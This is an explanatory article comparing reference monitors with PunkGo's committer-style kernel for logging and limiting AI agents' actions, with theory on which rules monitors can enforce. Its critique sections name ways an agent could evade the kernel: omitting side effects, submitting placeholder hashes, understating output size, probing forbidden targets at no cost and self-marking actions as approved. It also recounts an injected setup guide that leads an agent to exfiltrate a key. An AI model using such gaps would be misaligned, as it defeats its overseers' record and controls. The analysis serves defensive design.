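# Reference monitors and committer-style kernels for autonomous agents

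## What is a reference monitor, and what does a committer-style kernel do instead?

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that decides whether to allow each attempt by a program to read, change or run something the system protects. The idea comes from research on military computers in the early 1970s and became a standard for designing secure operating systems. In 2026, several research groups applied it to AI agents, which edit files, run programs and send messages on a person's behalf.

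A committer-style kernel does a narrower job than a reference monitor. It checks messages about an agent's actions against a set of permissions and records the ones that pass in a protected log. Something outside the kernel performs the actions. PunkGo, an open-source program from February 2026 by an independent researcher, works this way. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) says people have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their hardware, and presents PunkGo as a means to it.

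PunkGo runs as an ordinary program, unlike an operating-system kernel, which is the privileged core that controls a machine's memory and devices. Zhang measured PunkGo's speed on a Windows 11 desktop.

A reference monitor and a committer-style kernel differ in when they compare an agent's action with a list of permissions. People can easily confuse the two because both make this comparison and both can produce a log. Following one action from the model's text to the disk shows why the timing matters.

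### From text to a changed file

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot read or change a file by itself. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it choose and request actions and that turns the model's text into changes in the world.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to update a project's documentation. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model this request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command-running tool and the script `build_docs.sh`. The harness reads the call and passes it to the executor, the component that starts the process. The script writes new pages, and the file store keeps them after the script ends. A component that makes a change durable in this way is a sink. Code repositories and payment services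 are also sinks. Any change outside the agent, such as the new pages on the disk, is an effect. The harness then returns the script's output to the model as text, and the model proposes its next step.

Suppose the agent may run scripts but may change only files under `workspace/docs`. The script rebuilds the pages there, as its name suggests, but it also changes `workspace/config/deploy.yaml`, which the agent has no permission to change. An attacker may have planted that line, or a colleague may have added it two years ago for a good reason and forgotten about it. The model may never have read the script.

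The restriction comes from one of Zhang's tests, in which an agent could change only targets matching `workspace/docs/*`. Zhang tried seven cases, including a permitted change, a change outside the boundary and an attempt to change the system's own privileged targets. All seven came out as intended. None of them involved a script with a side effect, which is a difficult case because the tool call contains the script's name and the damage happens later, inside a running process.

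### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force had a similar worry about people. It wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, called the threat the "malicious user", meaning someone who has legitimate access to the machine and runs programs on it to get at other people's data. Locks on the computer room don't stop such a user. The panel concluded that the defence had to be part of whatever controls the execution of programs, and had to limit each program to the references its user was entitled to make.

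The reference monitor was the panel's name for that defence. It stands between subjects (users and programs) and objects (files, devices, other programs). One can picture its rules as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists the permitted kinds of access. In the running example the agent's row contains "write" under every file in `workspace/docs` and no such entry under `deploy.yaml`. Anderson kept the concept apart from its implementation, the "reference validation mechanism", and set three requirements for the implementation:

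1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. No reference to a protected object may go around the check.
3. It must be so small that people can analyse and test all of it, and can be sure that they have left nothing out.

Designers tend to overlook a consequence of the second requirement. Anderson wrote that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small.

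Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which did the work mostly with the memory check switched off. The design therefore failed the second requirement, because the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself was counted as the reference monitor, the design failed the third requirement instead, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test completely. Anderson could also point to several successful break-ins.

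Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated the second requirement as a general principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it makes remembered decisions suspect, since permissions may have changed in the meantime. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for keeping the protection mechanism small. Ordinary use doesn't reveal a flaw that opens an improper path, because ordinary users don't try such paths. Finding the flaw requires reading the code line by line, which nobody can do with a very large program.

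A system's trusted computing base consists of all the parts whose failure would break its security guarantees. "Trusted" means that the guarantees depend on these parts, whether or not the parts are trustworthy. The base includes the reference monitor, the hardware it runs on, and any software that could overwrite it.

The trusted base tends to be larger than the monitor's designers would like. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, has a monitor that checks each tool call before execution. By default, a compiled core whose functions carry mathematical proofs does the checking, but the compiler and the runtime system are still in the trusted base. Someone also has to protect the path between the monitor and the tools against modification, and the application has to describe its tools and their effects correctly. Even a perfectly correct monitor cannot enforce a rule that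 is missing from the policy.

### Where the check has to stand

A monitor between the harness and the executor receives the request to run `build_docs.sh`, which doesn't mention `deploy.yaml`. The monitor can either refuse to run the script, leaving the documentation out of date, or allow the script and both of its writes. *Kairos* (2026), a security system for agents, notes that monitors at this layer cover only the actions an agent declares. *Kairos* puts its own monitor on the host computer, where input and output pass, and relies on an isolation layer that leaves the agent no other channel.

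Anderson's report already contains a version of this problem. He thought a secure query system was feasible on the machines of 1972, as long as users could only use the query facilities and could not write programs. Existing systems could not handle general programming safely. An agent with a handful of fixed tools, each with known effects, resembles the query system, and a check on its tool calls can come close to complete mediation. If the same agent gets a tool that runs arbitrary commands, it becomes a general programming user, and the check on its tool calls no longer covers the files.

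*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call and makes its decisions without language models. The paper explicitly evaluates the monitor against Anderson's criteria. It concedes that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof and that it meets the third criterion only through a matcher that works on the form of the text, which an adversary can evade.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) moves the check down to system calls, the requests by which a running program asks the operating system to open a file or start another program. In the running example, the script's attempt to open `deploy.yaml` for writing would reach the monitor as a separate access request. The monitor could block that call and allow the writes to `workspace/docs`, so the agent would still finish its task. System calls are the right place to enforce a file restriction, but when a prepared profile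 does not cover a request, a language model judges whether the access is necessary and safe, and nobody can analyse a language model completely, as Anderson's third requirement demands. The system also stores decisions for reuse during the agent's run, and can extend an approval from one resource to everything beneath a parent resource. Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about remembered decisions applies to both practices.

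### Deciding is not performing

A reference monitor can meet all of these requirements without carrying out the action itself. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor holds, then lets the visitor walk through. Similarly, in their first hardware example, a special register holds two numbers that define the region of memory a program may use. An extra circuit in the path to memory checks every address against that region, but the processor does the reading and writing.

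A formal definition from 2026 makes the separation explicit. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor for language-model agents as an initial state $\mu_0$, drawn from a set of possible states $\Sigma$, and two functions:

$$\text{mdecide} : \Sigma \to \text{Tool} \to \text{Val}^* \to \text{Resp} \times \Sigma$$

$$\text{mnext} : \Sigma \to \text{Lab} \to \Sigma$$

The first function takes the monitor's current state, the name of a tool and a list of argument values, and returns a response and a new state. The second updates the state after the agent takes a step, which is described by a label. In a simple monitor, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use. Suppose the set starts with a web reader and a mail tool, and the rules revoke the mail tool once the agent has read an untrusted page. After the agent reads such a page, only the web reader remains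 in the set, and the monitor refuses the next request to send mail. The tools that read pages and send mail run outside the monitor.

Other monitors do perform the action. A conventional operating system, for example, checks whether a program may write to a file and then carries out the write. To be a reference monitor, a kernel must decide before the effect occurs, but whether the kernel also performs the action doesn't matter. *AgentBouncer* performs no actions but still meets this requirement, since a system call proceeds only if it is allowed.

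A reference monitor decides before a tool runs, so the tool can still fail after the monitor has approved the call. *Agenra* therefore counts an approved attempt against the agent's quota even when the outcome is unknown. A list of approvals records what the agent was allowed to do, but an accurate list of effects requires information collected after the call.

The decision can also come late. *Kairos* holds outgoing effects in a staging area while the agent keeps working, and validates them just before they become durable. It calls this validation at commit, and it prevents bad effects. "Commit" has a different meaning in PunkGo, where a message commits when it enters the log, usually after the effect has already happened.

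### "A committer, not an executor"

Zhang describes the PunkGo kernel as "a *committer*, not an executor". It validates and records actions but "does not spawn or run external processes on behalf of any actor". In PunkGo, an actor is whoever submits an action. For an agent, that means the model, the harness and the executor together. The actor runs the command or writes the file, then sends the kernel a submission, which is a message reporting the action.

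Like a reference monitor, PunkGo does not perform actions itself, but it receives the report of a program run only after the program has finished. The submission must include the program's exit code, which is the number a process returns when it ends, and a cryptographic fingerprint of its output. Neither exists before then.

Here are the two orders of events, with the script's write to `deploy.yaml` as the example:

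| Step | Reference monitor on file access | Committer-style kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request: the script asks to open the file for writing | Effect: the script changes the file |
| 2 | Decision: the monitor refuses, because the file lies outside `workspace/docs` | Submission: the actor reports to the kernel that it ran the script |
| 3 | Effect: none here; an allowed write would take place now | Validation: the kernel checks the report's form and the actor's permissions |
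| 4 | Record: the system logs the refusal, if it keeps a log | Record: the kernel enters the report in its log |

In the right-hand column, the report is about the script, which the agent is allowed to run, so the kernel accepts it. The log contains a correct entry for the script but may contain nothing about `deploy.yaml`. A more conscientious actor might notice the second write and submit it separately. The kernel would reject that submission because the target is outside the agent's boundary, but the file would stay changed, and by default PunkGo keeps no entry for a rejected submission.

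*Right to History* states in the caption to its architecture diagram that agents "cannot directly access system resources". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preprint, in which actors execute programs themselves and Zhang lists the kernel's lack of execution containment as a limitation. The more detailed account in the rest of the preprint is the one to rely on, because it is the only one that fits the format of the submissions.

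An actor could choose to ask first. For example, a harness could submit a planned file change and write the file only if the kernel approves it. PunkGo can also hold certain submissions until a human approves them. With a well-behaved harness, the decision would then precede the effect, and the honest mistakes in the running example might be caught in time. But this order would depend on the actor, and PunkGo's threat model treats agents as untrusted. A restriction that works only when the restricted party cooperates does not meet Anderson's second requirement.

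PunkGo does aim to be a reference monitor for one object, its own log. Every new entry must pass through the kernel, which gives agents no operation for deleting or editing old entries. This protection depends on the agent's processes having no other route to the stored data. Zhang states that the design does not defend against anyone with administrator rights on the machine.

What belongs in the trusted computing base depends on the same distinction. Zhang includes the kernel's own parts, such as the event log and the boundary checker, excludes agents and external tools, and assumes that the hardware works. (Zhang at one point calls the kernel "verified", but the arguments for it are proof sketches, and machine-checked verification is future work.) This list is sensible for guaranteeing that no agent can quietly rewrite the log, but it is too short for guaranteeing that the agent changes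 nothing outside `workspace/docs`. The second guarantee also depends on whatever confines the script, and PunkGo leaves that job to the actor.

Zhang's design addresses a gap in operating systems' system-call logs, which can show that some process opened some file but don't connect this with the agent's task or the permission under which the agent acted. PunkGo records actions at the level at which people talk about them, and it doesn't depend on the internals of one operating system. Zhang states that the kernel records what agents claim to have done, and sees the value in a durable account of who claimed what, when and under what authorization, which can help settle disputes. A component that never starts a process can also be smaller than one that does, which makes it easier to examine.

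Saltzer and Schroeder called this general strategy compromise recording. It replaces an elaborate mechanism that prevents every loss with a simpler one that reliably shows that a loss has occurred. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the next person to open it will notice. They reported that computer systems rarely used the approach, because a break-in seldom leaves physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including any internal record of the tampering. PunkGo's protected log addresses the risk of erased records. It helps less with actions that leave no visible evidence, since the script's change to `deploy.yaml` enters the log only if the actor reports it and the kernel accepts the report.

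## How does a committer-style kernel process an action?

PunkGo's kernel puts every submission through the same seven steps, whether the actor is reporting a one-line edit or a program that ran for an hour. Its only information about the action is the actor's description, which it checks against the actor's permissions. It also charges for the action and records it in the log.

### What a submission contains

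Zhang defines an action as a tuple, meaning an ordered list, of five items:

$$A = (\text{actor}, \text{type}, \text{target}, \text{payload}, \text{timestamp})$$

The first item is the submitter's registered name. The target is the name of the thing acted on, such as `workspace/docs/index.md`. The payload holds the details, and the timestamp gives the time in nanoseconds. (In PunkGo's code for version 0.5.0, the timestamp is optional.) The type is one of four words:

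- `observe` records that the actor looked at something.
- `create` makes a new actor or a new envelope, which is a temporary grant of permissions.
- `mutate` reports a change of state. For a file, the actor writes the new version itself and submits a description that includes a fingerprint of the content.
- `execute` reports that the actor ran a program, and with what result.

In the running example, the harness has just run `build_docs.sh`. Its submission might have `docs-agent` as the actor, `execute` as the type and `workspace/build_docs.sh` as the target. The actor chooses the target, and each action has only one. Running a script that rewrites forty files is therefore one action with one target, unless the harness also submits a `mutate` for each file.

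### Writable targets and envelopes

Every actor has a list of writable targets. Each entry pairs a pattern with a type of action, so for an actor $p$ the list is a set

$$W(p) \subseteq \text{Pattern} \times \text{ActionType}$$

The kernel uses default deny, so it rejects an action unless an entry matches both its target and its type. The entry (`workspace/docs/*`, `mutate`) lets an agent report changes to documentation pages but doesn't let it report running a script, even one in that folder. The agent in the running example needs a second entry for that, such as (`workspace/build_docs.sh`, `execute`).

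The root actor, which has full privileges, starts with an entry that matches everything. PunkGo's code reserves targets that begin with `system/` or `ledger/` for root.

`observe` is an exception to default deny. Zhang's formal rule covers all four action types, but one of Zhang's tests requires `observe` to be exempt, and PunkGo's code lets every actor observe any target. A comment in the code marks this as the place to add read restrictions once several people share a kernel. The exemption makes sense for a recorder, because if an agent has already read a password file, refusing its report would only lose the record of that read.

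PunkGo treats humans and agents differently. Nobody can delete or demote a human actor. An agent must have a creator and a stated purpose, and only humans can create one. Unlike a human, an agent also needs an active envelope for every type of action except `observe`.

An envelope contains a budget, a list of targets and a list of action types. Its issuer cannot grant more than the issuer's own permissions. PunkGo's code adds optional fields such as a duration, rules for when to wait for a human, and an interval at which the kernel logs a progress summary. For instance, a setting of 500 produces a summary each time the agent's total budget use passes a multiple of 500. The envelope ends when its budget or time runs out, or when a human revokes it.

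An agent can pass part of its envelope on to another existing agent. The new envelope's targets and action types must fall within those of the old one, and its budget cannot exceed what the first agent has left. An agent that has spent 60 of its 100 units can pass on at most 40.

An agent's submission therefore has to satisfy two sets of permissions. The list of writable targets lasts as long as the agent does, while the envelope can be as narrow as a single short task. If someone asks the documentation agent to fix one page, the envelope can name only that page, and the kernel will then reject a report about any other page, even one on the agent's permanent list.

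### The seven steps

Suppose `build_docs.sh` has finished normally and printed 2,560 bytes of text. The harness submits the run, and the kernel does the following:

1. Validate. The kernel checks that the actor exists and is active, that the target and type match the actor's list, and that the envelope covers them too. It also rejects a submission with an empty actor name or an empty target.
2. Quote. It computes the cost of the action, which is 35 units here.
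3. Reserve. It checks that the envelope has 35 units available and locks them.
4. Validate payload. It checks the form of the details. For an `execute`, this means the fields in the table below.
5. Settle. It turns the locked units into spent ones.
6. Append. It writes an entry to the log and updates a tree of fingerprints that makes later changes detectable. The entry has a sequence number and contains the submission, along with the energy reserved and spent.
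7. Receipt. It returns a receipt to the actor, consisting of the entry's identifier, its position in the log and its fingerprint.

A failure at any step ends the process without a log entry.

The kernel takes one submission at a time, and no other component may write to the log. Zhang calls this the "sole committer" design. If two agents submit at the same moment, one waits. This gives the log a single order and prevents two submissions from spending the same units. Zhang notes that spreading the kernel over several machines would require a consensus protocol, which lets machines agree on one order of events, and would mean redoing the arguments for the kernel's guarantees.

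The fourth step is where an `execute` differs most from the other types. Its payload has these fields:

| Field | Required form | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| `input_oid` | `sha256:` and 64 hexadecimal digits | The command, its arguments, environment and working directory |
| `output_oid` | `sha256:` and 64 hexadecimal digits | The program's output and error messages |
| `exit_code` | Integer | The number the process returned when it ended |
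| `artifact_hash` | `sha256:` and 64 hexadecimal digits | The raw bytes of the output |
| `output_bytes` | Integer, optional | The size of the output, used for the cost |

The SHA-256 function turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. The first two fields are object identifiers. Each contains the fingerprint of some stored data, so anyone who has the data can recompute the fingerprint and compare the two.

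The kernel checks that the four required fields are present, that each has the right type, and that the identifiers are in the right format. According to PunkGo's documentation for version 0.4.0, it does not verify whether the identifiers point to actual content. A string of 64 zeros has the right format, so it would pass.

Zhang defends this as a deliberate choice and compares it with Certificate Transparency, the public logs of certificates that identify websites. Those logs record that an authority issued a certificate, without checking whether its contents are correct. PunkGo's check will catch a badly written harness that omits the exit code, but it can't catch a false report in the right format.

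### What an action costs

PunkGo budgets agents' actions in "energy", an accounting unit with no fixed relation to electricity. Zhang compares it to the quotas of processor time that operating systems give to programs. The budget stops one agent from flooding the kernel with submissions, and asking for human approval also uses energy.

New energy comes from a formula. At start-up, the kernel reads a figure $\lambda$ for the machine's computing capacity from a configuration file. Over an interval $\Delta t$ it produces $\lambda \cdot \Delta t$ units and divides them among the actors in proportion to their shares:

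$$\text{receive}(p,t) = \frac{\text{share}(p)}{\sum_{q} \text{share}(q)} \cdot \lambda \cdot \Delta t$$

If two agents have shares of 3 and 1 and the kernel produces 100 units, they get 75 and 25. By version 0.4.0, only agents took part in this distribution, and humans received a single starting balance. The user can set the capacity figure to anything, since the kernel doesn't measure the hardware.

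In the version that Zhang tested, an `observe` is free, a `create` costs 10 and a `mutate` costs 15. The cost of an `execute` depends on the size of its output:

$$\text{cost}(\text{execute}) = 25 + \left\lfloor \frac{\text{output\_bytes}}{256} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For the 2,560 bytes in the example, the cost is 25 + 10 = 35.

Zhang tested the budget with an envelope of 100 units and a series of `mutate` actions. The first six succeeded, and each reduced the balance by 15, leaving 10. The kernel refused the seventh for insufficient energy and left the balance unchanged.

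By version 0.5.0, PunkGo had added a charge for each log entry of 1 unit plus 1 for every full 1,024 bytes of payload. A small `mutate` now uses 16 units, the `execute` in the example uses 36, and even an `observe` uses at least 1. Zhang's test would have much the same result, because six `mutate` actions would use 96 units and leave 4. According to a comment in the code, the charge gives actors a reason to store large content elsewhere and put only a fingerprint in the log.

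The formula for `execute` is weak because it calculates budget use from an output size that the actor reports. The field is optional, and the code counts a missing value as zero. Suppose a program prints one mebibyte (1,048,576 bytes). Under the older formula, the action uses 25 + 4,096 = 4,121 units if the actor reports the size, and 25 if the actor leaves the field out. With a budget of 100, the kernel refuses the first submission and logs the second. The program has already run in both cases, so the log omits the run whose output size was reported.

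Zhang also relies on energy to justify keeping no record of rejected submissions. Security logs normally include failed attempts, since a run of them can reveal someone probing for gaps. Zhang argues that an agent can't keep probing PunkGo for long because each attempt consumes energy. But the kernel rejects an out-of-bounds action in step 1, before it calculates the energy required in step 2 or locks anything in step 3. As Zhang describes the process, an agent could try a thousand forbidden targets without using any energy. Logging rejections, which Zhang mentions as an optional extension, would be a more direct remedy.

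### Waiting for a human

An envelope can contain hold rules, which specify which actions need a person's approval. Like a writable target, a hold rule pairs a pattern with types of action. For example, a rule with the pattern `external/*` and the type `execute` stops every reported program run on a target under `external/`.

The kernel applies hold rules during step 1. When an action matches one, the kernel computes the cost, locks that amount in the envelope and writes a hold request to the log. It then tells the actor that the action is on hold and skips steps 2 to 7. The envelope stays active, so the agent can keep submitting other actions while it waits.

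The human's answer is itself a `mutate` action, whose target is `ledger/hold/` followed by the request's identifier. Targets under `ledger/` belong to root, so the approver seems to need root's privileges, although Zhang writes only that "a human actor" responds.

If the human approves, the kernel resubmits the original action to itself with two markers added to the payload. `_hold_approved` turns off the hold check, which would otherwise stop the action a second time, and `_hold_reserved_cost` prevents a double charge. All the other checks run again, so the action fails despite the approval if someone revoked the envelope while the request was waiting. Repeating these checks is a sound answer to Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about remembered decisions.

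The markers travel in the payload, and actors write their own payloads. An agent could therefore mark its own action as approved unless the kernel strips or refuses markers that come from outside. Zhang lists approval bypass among the threats that the design covers but doesn't describe such a filter.

If the human rejects the request, or it expires unanswered, the kernel keeps 20% of the locked amount, rounded up, and releases the rest. In Zhang's test, an envelope held 1,000 units, 15 of them locked for a `mutate`. After the rejection, the kernel kept $\lceil 0.2 \times 15 \rceil = 3$ units, leaving 997. Zhang chose the rate after measurements put the work done before a decision at roughly 15 to 25% of an action's total cost. Zhang leaves open what rate would work best against an agent that plans around it.

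The charge is a mild deterrent. At 3 units per rejection, a person would have to read and refuse 29 `mutate` requests in a row before an agent with a budget of 100 had too little left to lock 15 for the next. Locking limits an agent more when requests pile up. Six unanswered `mutate` requests lock 90 of the 100 units, and the remaining 10 aren't enough for a seventh.

A held program run can pass PunkGo's checks only if the program has already finished, although a comment in the code describes the hold as happening "before execution". Approval sends the original payload through step 4, which requires an exit code and an output fingerprint, and these don't exist until the program finishes. If an agent submitted only a plan to run a program, it would fail the payload check even after approval. A planned file change can pass because the harness can compute the new content's fingerprint before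 writing it.

### How fast the kernel records

Zhang measured version 0.2.1 of the kernel on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-14700K processor, 64 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. The latency test timed 200 submissions of each type after 20 warm-up runs. The throughput test counted how many submissions the kernel committed one after another in five seconds.

| Type | Median time | 95th percentile | Slowest | Commits per second |
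|---|---|---|---|---|
| `observe` | 0.67 ms | 0.88 ms | 1.76 ms | 450 |
| `create` | 1.27 ms | 1.67 ms | 3.31 ms | 396 |
| `mutate` | 1.27 ms | 1.68 ms | 15.47 ms | 392 |
| `execute` | 1.26 ms | 1.81 ms | 2.73 ms | 393 |

A mixture of all four types reached 412 commits per second. Zhang timed the hold path separately, with only eight runs. The median time was 0.75 ms to trigger a hold, 2.24 ms to approve one and 1.39 ms to reject one, excluding the time a person needs to decide.

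These times measure how long the kernel takes to record an action. An `execute` takes no longer than a `mutate` because the kernel handles both as reports, and timing starts after the program has finished. If building the documentation takes ten minutes, logging it adds about a millisecond. Zhang declines to compare these times with those of AIOS, an operating system for agents, because the AIOS times include the work of the language model and the tools.

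The results of the two tests don't quite match. If each `mutate` commit takes 1.27 ms, a single writer should complete almost 790 per second, twice the measured rate. The likely reason is the length of the log. Zhang reports that every commit loads all the fingerprints in the tree, so commits slow down as entries accumulate. The latency test timed a few hundred submissions, while the throughput test ended with about 2,000 entries in the log.

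Other figures in the preprint support this explanation. Producing a proof that an entry is in the log requires loading the same fingerprints, and it took 1.4 ms with 1,000 entries and 19 ms with 10,000. If commits slow down at the same pace, the kernel would process about 50 per second with 10,000 entries, and each commit would take about a fifth of a second with 100,000. Both commit estimates are extrapolations. Zhang tried to run the benchmarks with 100,000 entries but found it impractical because filling the log took too long.

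Zhang estimates that typical personal use involves hundreds to low thousands of actions a day and considers the kernel fast enough for that. Even the extrapolated rates would be sufficient. But at 1,000 actions a day, a log reaches 100,000 entries in just over three months, and a record that people are supposed to keep as a matter of right will grow much longer. Zhang calls loading fingerprints the critical bottleneck and lists a fix as future work.

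### From version 0.2.0 to the hooks

PunkGo became a committer in the present sense after its first version. According to its version table, 0.1.0 introduced actors, energy, permissions and the protected log, and 0.2.0 added the rule that the "kernel commits, agent executes". This rule replaced a section of the original specification on "execute encapsulation", which suggests that the kernel was at first meant to run programs itself. A comment in the 0.5.0 code still reflects the older design, listing "executes" between reserving energy and settling, where the payload check now happens.

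Later versions did not change the basic procedure. Version 0.3.0 fixed a fault that starved actors of energy. Version 0.4.0 added a guard against running two kernels at once, which matters because the design depends on a single writer. Since version 0.5.0, the kernel has used a cryptographic key to sign its checkpoints, which are short summaries of the log's state. PunkGo's documentation page *Module runtime* covers version 0.5.1, the latest as of October 2026. It lists the same steps as Zhang's preprint, except that the last one is now called "post-commit".

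The kernel has no direct access to what a coding agent does, so PunkGo's companion program, punkgo-jack, sends it submissions using hooks, which are points where a harness calls an outside program. When a hook fires, punkgo-jack turns the event into a submission and passes it to the kernel, which commits it and issues a receipt. The documentation for punkgo-jack 0.4.0 lists six hooks for the coding agent Claude Code, with support for a second agent, Cursor, still planned. By version 0.5.4, PunkGo had ten hooks for Claude Code and nine for Cursor. PunkGo's GitHub page now also names a third coding agent, Codex CLI.

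Developers of other agents could already connect them in version 0.4.0 by giving the model a logging tool. Hooks are better for keeping a record, because the harness triggers them whether or not the model reports anything.

If the kernel isn't running when a hook fires, punkgo-jack tries to start it. If that fails, punkgo-jack stores the event in a buffer and submits it later. This keeps a crash from leaving a gap in the record, but until the kernel is back, the event stays in ordinary storage outside the protected log. The kernel assigns sequence numbers when it commits, so a delayed event is ordered by when it was committed rather than when it occurred.

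All the test results for PunkGo come from Zhang, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation. Zhang's measurements predate the signed checkpoints and the additional charge for log entries. The code and benchmark scripts are public, so anyone with a similar desktop could repeat the tests on a current version.

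## What can each kind of kernel prevent?

A mechanism can prevent an event only if it can step in before the event happens. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run. Their results show which rules PunkGo's kernel can enforce on an agent, and why the restriction to `workspace/docs` isn't one of them.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

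Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave the first general result. Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not on later steps or on other runs the program might have made.

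Let $\sigma$ be a run, written as a sequence of events, and let $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ mean that the run is acceptable. A rule that a halting monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run separately. A program obeys it if $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ is true of every run $\sigma$ the program can make.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a bad beginning. If $\tau$ is a finite run and $\tau\sigma$ is the same run continued by $\sigma$, then $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma\; \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$.
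3. Every bad run goes bad after a finite number of steps. If $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, then $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. The restriction to `workspace/docs` is one example. A run violates it with the first write to a file outside that folder, and restoring the file's old contents doesn't undo the violation.

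"The agent eventually updates the documentation" is not a safety property. However long the agent delays, it could still make the update in its next step, so the monitor never reaches a point where it should halt the agent. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

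The rule "the agent's messages reveal nothing about the password" fails the first condition. Whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have sent if the password had been different, and one run doesn't contain that information. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

Schneider describes the monitor for that ban as a security automaton, a machine with a set of states and a list of the events it accepts in each state. This one has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the first state it accepts every event, and reading a file moves it to the second. In the second state it accepts every event except sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the automaton has no transition for that event, so the monitor halts the program.

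A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but that isn't enough. The monitor must also receive a correct and complete account of the program's steps, be able to stop the program in time, and be protected from tampering by the program. Schneider adds that the people who write a rule about sending messages must identify every way of sending one, including obscure ones, and make the rule cover them all. Likewise, in the running example, a rule that covers only the harness's file-editing tool would miss the writes that `build_docs.sh` makes.

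### Monitors that hold actions back

Halting the agent is a drastic response to one bad write. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat the monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program wants to take and passes on a possibly different sequence. The outside world sees only what the monitor passes on. They distinguish four kinds of monitor by what each can do to the sequence:

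- A truncation automaton can only cut it off, like the monitors described above.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can cut the sequence off or add actions to it.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of a run that already obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocks every action would count as a good monitor for most rules.

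The extra powers let a monitor enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose a documentation page and the index that links to it must change together or not at all. A run that has changed only the page is unacceptable, but changing the index next makes it acceptable, so the rule violates the second of Schneider's conditions. A halting monitor has to refuse the change to the page, because the run might end there. An edit automaton can hold that change back and release both changes when the one to the index arrives. If it never arrives, the automaton releases neither. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) corrects the common belief that monitors can enforce only safety properties, which is true of monitors with simple responses but not of edit automata.

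Holding an action back is harder in practice because the program may need its result. *Kairos*, which applies the idea to agents, makes file changes in a copy that only the agent can see, so the agent can read back what it wrote. If the agent doesn't need a real answer to a network request, the monitor can hold the request at a proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent does need the real answer, the monitor must decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

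One of its examples shows the benefit of waiting. An attacker's setup guide leads an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Such scripts are common, so refusing them all would break legitimate work. The monitor holds the new file and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, which gives the decision-maker, by default a language model, a good reason to discard the script.

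On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in agents' tasks, this approach reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without a defence (85.1% against 82.7%). A strict version that refused anything its policy did not clearly allow was about as secure, but agents completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. The developers ran these tests themselves. The decision-maker can be wrong, but a wrong refusal or a late decision causes no external damage, because *Kairos*, given its isolation layer, guarantees that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.

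### Events a monitor can only observe

Schneider's model assumes that the monitor can stop every event, although he recognized that it can't stop the passage of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for such events by dividing the set $\Sigma$ of all events into controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, and a set $O$ of events that it can only observe. If an event in $O$ breaks the rule, the monitor detects the violation but can't prevent it.

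A monitor can use events that it can observe but not prevent. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent failures or stop the clock, so it couldn't enforce a ban on failures. But it can enforce this rule by refusing logins until the three time units have passed.

To state the general condition, let $U$ be the set of possible runs, including their beginnings, and let $P$ be the set of runs that obey the rule. $\Sigma^{*}$ contains all finite sequences of events, and $\Sigma^{\infty}$ contains the infinite ones as well. The rule has to satisfy

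$$\forall \sigma \in U:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \big(\sigma^{<i} \notin \Sigma^{*}\cdot O\big) \wedge \big(\forall \tau \in \Sigma^{\infty}:\ \sigma^{<i}\tau \notin P \cap U\big)$$

Here $\sigma^{<i}$ consists of the first $i$ events of $\sigma$. The formula means that every run that breaks the rule has a beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an event the monitor can only observe. Basin and colleagues call this $(U,O)$-safety. If $O$ is empty and every sequence of events is possible, it reduces to ordinary safety.

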